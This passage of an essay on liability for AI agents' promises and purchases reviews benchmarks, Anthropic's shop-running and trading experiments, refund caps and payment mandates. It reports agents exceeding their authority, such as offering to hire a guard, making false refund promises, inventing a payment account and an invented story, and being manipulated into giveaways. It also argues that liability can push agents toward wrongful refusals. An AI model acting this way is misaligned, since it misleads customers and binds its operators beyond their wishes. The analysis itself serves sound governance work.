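These scores don't show how often agents exceed their authority, because an agent can also fail by choosing the wrong product or completing only part of the customer's request. Yao and colleagues examined 36 of GPT-4o's failures in the shop and attributed only about a quarter to wrong decisions about the rules. More than half involved wrong details or wrong information.

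Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can also pass the original test after breaking the rules, for example by processing a return without the customer's confirmation, which the policy requires. An agent that leaves the database correct but wrongly tells the customer that £400 is on its way would presumably also pass, since the scoring checks for missing information rather than false promises. *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains that the second version of the test, τ²-bench, also checks statements about the conversation, which could catch some of these errors. But *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), which used 164 tasks from the latest version to study policy violations, had to add its own violation labels because the existing labels mostly covered outcomes.

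*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tests agents on customer-management software and distinguishes breaking a prohibition from doing the work badly. In 165 of its tasks, there is something the agent must not do or change. Over sixteen runs of these tasks, or 2,640 attempts, the agents respected every prohibition 91.2% of the time but fully completed the task only 66.8% of the time. In nearly three-quarters of the failures, the agents did the work badly but broke no prohibition. They broke one in the other 232 failures, or about one in eleven of all attempts.

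Breaking a rule in one task out of eleven is a high rate for a company that has to honour the results. But every task in the test contained something forbidden, and most customer chats don't. If one real chat in ten gave the agent a similar opportunity, and it behaved as it did in the test, it would break a rule in about 0.9% of chats.

The most useful tests for disputes about promises would assess what agents say as well as what they do. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test for voice agents, counts "stating a policy incorrectly" as a violation. Voice agents may need such tests more than chatbots do, because Sierra found that voice agents perform worse than text agents even in ideal conditions, and much worse with realistic call audio.

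### AI agents that run shops

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an AI agent ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, with help from the testing company Andon Labs. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees. In the first phase, when the agent used Claude Sonnet 3.7, employees talked it into giving out many discount codes, and it let others use them to reduce prices it had already quoted. It also sold metal cubes at a loss and gave one away.

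Anthropic reports that an employee told the shop's agent that a 25% staff discount made little sense when 99% of the customers were staff. The agent announced that it would get rid of discount codes, but was offering them again within days. For a while it also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. A customer who did so could fairly argue that they had paid as the shop instructed.

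Anthropic had let the agent set prices, so most of these discounts were bad decisions rather than breaches of authority. If a real retailer did the same, its agent would have actual authority to set prices, and customers wouldn't need to rely on apparent authority. The retailer would usually have to honour a foolish discount, just as it would if a manager had offered it.

For the second phase, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, gave the shopkeeper agent better tools and added a second AI agent as chief executive, which had to approve the shopkeeper's financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The chief executive approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic notes that both agents used the same model and so shared many weaknesses.

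The shop started making money, and its agents got much better at ordinary sales. Anthropic partly credits a rule requiring the shopkeeper to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. The agents still had trouble with unusual requests. The shopkeeper offered an employee $10 an hour to guard the fridge, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the offer was well below California's minimum wage. Both agents were also ready to agree to a contract fixing the price of onions months in advance, until an employee told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts.

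Anthropic suspects that many of these problems came from training the models to be helpful. Developers reward models for answers that people like, and customers like having their requests granted. This explanation is plausible, but the project didn't test it by comparing the models with ones trained differently. The explanation also doesn't account for Cursor's one-device rule, which customers disliked.

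The customers were unusual too, since many were trying to make the agent fail. Anthropic also lent the shop to The Wall Street Journal's newsroom. According to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, reporters soon persuaded the agent to cut every price to zero and give away a PlayStation 5, and the business ended up more than $1,000 in the red. Few ordinary shoppers would try that hard, though the customer who reportedly got an 80% discount from a British shop's chatbot tried nearly as hard.

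Andon Labs has since opened a public shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, managed by an AI agent called Luna. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that a visitor tried and failed to bargain down the price of a $75 hoodie. But Luna has not always remembered its own rules. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that it dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but had forgotten the staff policy it had written. An agent could forget a refund policy in the same way.

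Lukas Petersson, who co-founded Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) that he doubted humans could now do much better than the company's agents. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and Schäfer reported in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* (September 2026) that the shop was losing money. But a new shop can lose money for many reasons, and one shop is too small a sample to estimate an error rate.

### AI agents that trade with each other

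When AI agents act for both buyers and sellers, the buyer's agent can also fail its user. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which agents for up to 100 customers dealt with agents for up to 300 restaurants or building contractors. Each customer's agent had to find the cheapest business that met all the customer's requirements. The researchers tested models current in 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and some smaller open models.

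In a test of how the order of offers affected them, the agents accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. When the search tool returned 100 businesses instead of three, the benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. The models also differed widely in how well they resisted misleading claims by sellers.

An agent that takes the first acceptable offer has ignored an instruction to find the lowest price, but it may not have broken any limit that the seller could know about. Its user would normally be bound, like the shopper whose agent pays £1,000 for a sofa worth £900. One small model, Qwen3-14b, had the more serious problem that it sometimes kept buying without any clear basis for its choices. In that case the user might be able to argue that the seller should have noticed.

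In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real goods for 69 employees. In December 2025, each employee told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and Anthropic gave each person's agent $100 to spend. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without asking anyone to approve them. In surveys, the employees generally rated the deals as fair.

Anthropic also ran versions of the market in which some people had the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 and others the weaker Haiku 4.5. Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku for the same item when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12. Opus sold one broken bicycle for $65, and Haiku sold the same one for $38. People with the weaker agent rated their deals just as fair, so users may not notice when an agent serves them badly.

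In one deal, an agent bought a man a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. In another, an agent arranging a day out with a colleague's dog invented a story about moving into a new home. The story was harmless, but an agent that invented a fact about the bicycle could make its user liable for misrepresentation. The experiment is weak evidence of how often this would happen among strangers, because the participants were all volunteers from the same company and had little reason to cheat.

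### What a 1% error rate means

At the 1% error rate assumed earlier, the furniture retailer's chatbot makes 1,000 false promises in 100,000 chats a year, or nearly three a day. If each one obliges the retailer to pay a £400 refund, the total is £400,000, or £4 for every chat. Even if only one misled customer in four claims the refund, the cost is £1 a chat.

A 1% error rate is also easy to miss in testing. If the retailer reads 100 test chats, there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that it will find no false promises. It would have to read about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the error rate were 0.1%, which would still mean 100 false promises a year, it would have to read about 3,000.

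These calculations assume that the test chats resemble real ones. If all the errors come from one misunderstood rule, such as the rule on refunds for sofas damaged in delivery, and none of the test questions cover it, the retailer could read 3,000 chats and find nothing. But such an error is easier to find and fix if the retailer writes test questions for each rule, because a chatbot that always gets a rule wrong will fail the first question about it.

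## How much authority should an AI agent be given?

Testing will miss some errors, so a company also has to decide how much harm one error can do. Suppose the furniture retailer instructs its refund agent to approve refunds of up to £50 and pass anything larger to staff. The agent's payment tool accepts amounts up to £500, because nobody changed the default setting. The chat window is headed "Get your refund here" and shows no limit.

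The agent therefore has permission to refund up to £50 and the ability to refund up to £500, and a reasonable customer may think it can approve any ordinary refund. Because the tool allows larger refunds than the instructions do, the agent can refund £400 against the retailer's wishes. The retailer can prevent that payment by lowering the tool's limit to £50, but the agent can still write "I've approved your £400 refund."

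The British shop with the 80% discount code reportedly had the same problem. Hinojosa writes that its chatbot had no actual authority to issue discounts and that the checkout rejected the code, but that the customer already had the promise in writing.

Even a well-set limit leaves a lot undecided. In *The Authority Problem*, the law firm FBT Gibbons describes a user who lets an agent spend up to $500 on office supplies. The limit doesn't specify whether the agent may switch brands, start a subscription or pay extra for fast delivery. A cap also doesn't prevent a foolish purchase below it. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping bot that paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs, including taxes and fees.

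### Closing the gaps

The retailer can put its cap in ordinary code instead of in the agent's instructions. The language model then only proposes a refund, and a separate program checks the amount against the cap and the order record before paying. The cap therefore applies even if a customer persuades the model to propose a larger refund.

A cap on each refund is not enough, because a customer could ask for £50 eight times. The program also needs limits for each order and each day. Daily limits can fail when many chats run at once. Suppose the retailer allows £1,000 of refunds a day and has paid £950. If the program checks the total in two chats at the same moment, it finds £50 left each time and pays £50 in both. In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe a system from their company, ChainIT, that reserves the money before approving a payment, so the second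 request would fail. Caps like these take engineering work, and customers with valid claims above them have to wait.

The retailer can control what the agent says by making it quote prices and policies from approved text. The model chooses the relevant passage, and ordinary code inserts it word for word. Someone has to keep the passages up to date, and customers get less help with unusual questions. The model could also override a correct passage by adding "but we'll make an exception for you." A filter could block any message containing a sum of money that isn't in the approved text or the order record, but it would sometimes block harmless messages, such as one repeating a rival's price.

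A person or a fixed rule can decide payments above a certain amount. A rule works well when the facts are clear, as with refunding the delivery charge if the courier recorded a late delivery. A person is better at judging whether a scratch was there on arrival. The decision has to come before the agent says yes. If the agent promises £400 and a manager rejects the payment the next morning, the retailer may still owe the money.

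The person approving a payment also has to see exactly what the system will pay. Blackburn and colleagues point out that staff can approve one payment on screen while the system sends a different one. Their design ties each approval to a digital fingerprint of the amount, the recipient and other details, so changing any of them invalidates the approval.

Confirmation takes staff time and slows the service. In *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), the law firm Goodwin recommends that shopping agents pause when a purchase involves an unusual merchant, an atypical amount or a new payment method. Goodwin thinks asking shoppers to review the terms before every purchase would reduce the risk more but make the agents less attractive. People who get too many requests may also start approving them without reading them. A second AI agent may not be a reliable substitute for human confirmation, since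 the one supervising Anthropic's shop approved most requests for leniency.

Telling customers about the limit is much cheaper. When someone asks for £400, the chat window could display: "This assistant can approve refunds up to £50. Our staff will decide yours by email." The customer then learns the limit just before they might rely on a promise. Ordinary code should display the notice, so that the model can't reword it. If the agent later claims it can make an exception, the rule in *Armagas* should protect the retailer, at least if the court applies apparent authority. The main drawback is that dishonest customers learn to keep their claims within the limit.

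Finally, the retailer should keep the messages, the notices it displayed, the version of the policy in force and any approvals. Staff need these records for the regular reviews that the CMA expects. Goodwin warns that a shopping agent's records have to show what the consumer reviewed and authorised, and when, so a ticked box is not enough. Records can't prevent a bad promise, and they will sometimes prove the customer right. They also contain personal data that the retailer has to protect.

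### Signed mandates for shopping agents

Payment companies are developing similar limits for agents that buy things. An agent often logs in as its user, so the shop can't tell which of them is buying. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends digital passes that name both the user and the agent. According to *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), a shop should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent is acting for a particular person, and that this person has permitted the action.

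Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, in September 2025. It relies on signed digital records called mandates. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* and the current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, describe how an agent can buy something while its user is away:

1. The agent repeats back what it thinks the shopper wants. The shopper approves the conditions, such as a grey sofa for no more than £900, on a screen that no language model controls. This creates a signed "open" mandate.
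2. The agent finds a sofa, and the retailer signs a record of the item and its price.
3. The agent signs a "closed" mandate for that purchase and presents it with the open one.
4. Ordinary code checks the purchase against the shopper's conditions. If the sofa costs £1,000, the check fails.

Each purchase has a checkout mandate, which goes to the retailer, and a payment mandate, which goes to the companies handling the payment. A retailer that is unsure what the shopper wants can make them come back and confirm. The Universal Commerce Protocol's *AP2 Mandates* requires the checkout mandate to contain the terms the retailer signed, so a shopper would find it hard to claim later that the agent had accepted a different price.

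The card networks have their own schemes. Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google and has published the code. Visa requires companies that offer shopping agents to register, verify users' instructions and keep records, according to Goodwin. The blog post *The Agent With Your Credit Card* (tianpan.co, 2026) reports that American Express has promised to cover mistaken purchases by agents registered on its network. The shopper and the shop would then not have to argue about the agent's authority.

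None of this had become a common standard by late 2026. In April, the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, began work on specifications based on AP2 and Verifiable Intent. Its *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* (2026) describes these specifications as still in development. EMVCo (2026), a technical body owned by six card networks, published a draft framework on 1 September and took comments until the end of that month. The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026) reports another joint project, to help card networks and digital wallets recognise trusted agents. About two dozen companies formed another standards group in August (Adams, *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group*, 2026).

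### Does a machine-readable limit count as notice?

Suppose a shopping agent buys a £1,000 sofa even though its user signed a £900 limit. The retailer can't rely on apparent authority if it knew about the limit, but its software may have received the limit without any employee seeing it. No court appears to have decided whether that counts as notice.

A limit on an agent's authority should probably count against a retailer that didn't know about it, if the limit was in the checkout mandate. AP2 requires the retailer to check the purchase against every condition in that mandate, so a retailer that joins the scheme and skips the check can hardly argue that its ignorance was reasonable. *How to Count AIs* (2026) goes further and proposes a public register of what each agent may do, for example commit a company to spending up to $10,000. A transaction above the limit would fail, like a card payment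 that exceeds the cardholder's limit, and the other side would not have to rely on what the agent said about its own authority.

But the retailer may never receive the limit. AP2's documentation gives a budget as an example of a payment condition, and the payment mandate goes to the payment companies rather than the retailer. To protect privacy, the agent reveals only the conditions needed for each check. If the retailer has hired its payment processor to do its checks, a court might treat what the processor received as notice to the retailer. If only the shopper's card company saw the limit, the retailer has a good case for holding the shopper to the purchase.

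Limits on total spending are harder still for a shop to check. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* describes a consumer who lets an agent spend $300 a month on groceries. The agent's fourth purchase exceeds the budget, although the card is valid and the shop has done nothing wrong. A shop that can't see the other purchases has no notice that the limit has been exceeded. EMVCo's draft proposes a shared service where shops and payment companies could look up what the consumer has authorised. If most shops came to use it, a court might find it unreasonable for a shop not to check.

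A purchase can also meet every recorded condition and still go beyond what the user wanted. FBT Gibbons imagines a user who asks an agent to reorder "the usual printer toner". The agent buys a substitute from a new supplier and pays extra for overnight delivery, all within its settings. The user could argue that the agent had no actual authority for this purchase. But a signed mandate is the user's own statement to the seller, which makes it better evidence of apparent authority than anything the agent says. If the software turned "£900" into "£9,000" and the user signed without noticing, the seller could normally rely on the higher figure.

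American credit-card law already uses apparent authority. Goodwin explains that a card payment counts as authorised if the person who initiated it had actual, implied or apparent authority, which arguably includes a payment by an agent that exceeded its instructions. A cardholder can still dispute a charge for goods that they didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed, and in practice the merchant usually bears that loss. If the merchant had received notice of a £900 limit, that would also help the cardholder argue that a £1,000 payment was unauthorised.

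These schemes offer little help to a company whose own agent deals with people. The retailer could give its refund agent a credential with a £50 limit. A customer's software might read the credential, but a person using a chat window can't, so the retailer still has to state the limit in words.

### Choosing a refund cap

The best cap depends on how much staff time the agent saves and how much its mistakes cost. Suppose 20,000 customers a year ask the retailer for a partial refund in return for keeping furniture they don't like. (All figures here are invented.) An employee spends £4 worth of time deciding each request. The agent costs almost nothing, but it wrongly approves 2% of requests. The accounts team finds these mistakes at the end of the month, before any money goes out, but by then the customers have missed the deadline for returning the furniture.

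If the promises bind the retailer, each mistake costs it the whole refund.

| Refund requested | Requests a year | Average refund | Expected loss per request | Yearly gain from using the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to £50 | 10,000 | £25 | £0.50 | £35,000 |
| £50 to £100 | 5,000 | £75 | £1.50 | £12,500 |
| £100 to £200 | 3,000 | £150 | £3 | £3,000 |
| £200 to £400 | 1,500 | £300 | £6 | −£3,000 |
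| Over £400 | 500 | £700 | £14 | −£5,000 |

The agent is worth using as long as the expected loss on a request is below the £4 it saves. The cap is therefore

£4 ÷ 0.02 = £200

With that cap, the retailer gains £50,500 a year. With no cap, it would gain £42,500.

The cap has to cover what the agent says as well as what it pays. Suppose the retailer limits only the payment tool. Staff decide the 2,000 larger requests, but the agent still wrongly tells 2% of those customers that they will get their money. Those 40 promises cost £16,000, and the yearly gain falls to £34,500. That is worse than having no cap, because the retailer pays staff to make the decisions and still has to honour the agent's mistaken promises.

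Suppose instead that the retailer can disclaim the promises. It refuses each mistaken refund, and dealing with each complaint costs £30. The expected loss is then 60p a request, whatever the size of the refund, so the retailer has no reason to set a cap. If the retailer owes only the reliance loss, and that is a quarter of the refund on average, the cap is £680.

| What the retailer owes for a mistaken promise | Cost of each mistake | Best cap for the retailer | What the agent should say |
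|---|---|---|---|
| The full refund | The refund | £200 | Above £200, only that staff will decide |
| The customer's reliance loss | A quarter of the refund, plus £30 | £680 | Above £680, only that staff will decide |
| Nothing | £30 | None | The retailer has little financial reason to restrict it |

The last row looks efficient only because it leaves out the losses to customers with mistaken promises of more than £50, which would total about £8,000 a year. A British retailer would also struggle to get that result. It could not truthfully display a notice that the agent can't agree refunds, and courts may find it unfair for a term to make every promise depend on later confirmation.

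A better option is for the agent to say only, "This looks eligible. We'll confirm by email within a week, and you can still return the sofa until then." That isn't a final promise, so the retailer can correct a mistake without breaking its word, and the customer loses little by waiting. The retailer would have to check claims weekly instead of monthly and accept some late returns.

### Does strict liability make agents safer, or only narrower?

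Contract liability for a promise is strict, meaning that the company has to pay however careful it was. The refund example can therefore show how strict liability affects an agent's design.

Suppose better testing would halve the agent's errors to 1% for £10,000 a year. If promises bind the retailer, the best cap rises to £400 and the yearly gain rises by £12,250, so the testing is worth paying for. Liability therefore gives the retailer a reason to make the agent safer, and the retailer can then give it more authority. If the retailer can disclaim the promises, the testing only prevents 200 complaints, which saves £6,000, so the retailer won't pay for it.

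If the testing costs £15,000, the retailer won't buy it under either rule. Strict liability then only leads the retailer to narrow what the agent may do, as critics of the rule predict. *The Agent Economy* (2026) argues that people who bear full liability for an agent will control it tightly, "limiting agent potential". Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability will hold back the use of agents unless companies have ways to manage and insure the risk.

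A narrower agent is still safer in one respect, because the £200 cap reduces the value of its mistaken promises from £37,500 to £21,500 a year, even though its error rate is the same. However, 2,000 customers then have to wait for an employee. That wait seems acceptable for refunds above £200, but less so if the retailer sends every request to staff out of caution.

A negligence rule can discourage useful agents too. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) considers a rule that requires more care from an agent with special skills, as the law does from human specialists. Developers might then avoid building specialised agents, even if those agents made fewer mistakes than general ones. Strict liability doesn't have this problem, because the retailer owes the same £400 whichever kind of agent promised it.

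The more serious objection is that strict liability for promises gives a retailer a reason to make its agent refuse doubtful requests, because the retailer must honour every mistaken promise but pays little for a mistaken refusal. Some customers would then lose refunds they were entitled to, and many wouldn't know it. Liability for promises therefore works best alongside consumer-law enforcement against wrongful refusals.

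### Does more control mean more responsibility?

The Hamm court held Aesthetify responsible partly because the company could set its chatbot's limits and had easily stopped the false answers. Another company might conclude that caps, filters and logs will be used against it, and that it is safer to run its agent without them.

It would be a mistake for a company to leave out safeguards so that it can claim it lacked control over its agent, because the court's test depends on the control a company has, whether or not it uses it. A retailer that puts an agent on its own website can always restrict it or switch it off. Without safeguards, the retailer is still responsible for the agent's answers, and more of them will be wrong. Lack of control is a better argument for a company that can't influence the answers, such as a small seller whose marketplace adds a chatbot to every listing.

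Logs carry some risk, since a retailer that finds invented refunds in its records and does nothing is in a worse position than one that never knew. It can avoid this by correcting the agent. Having no records is also risky. Air Canada lost partly because it could not show that it had taken care, and FBT Gibbons expect that if nobody can reconstruct how an agent reached a decision, the loss may fall on the company best placed to keep the records. *Delegation Rights* would explicitly hold an agent's provider responsible for failing to keep required logs.

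Some controls also reduce what a company owes. A clear notice in the chat window that the agent can promise at most £50 is evidence that the retailer controls the agent, but it makes it unreasonable for a customer to rely on a promise of £400.
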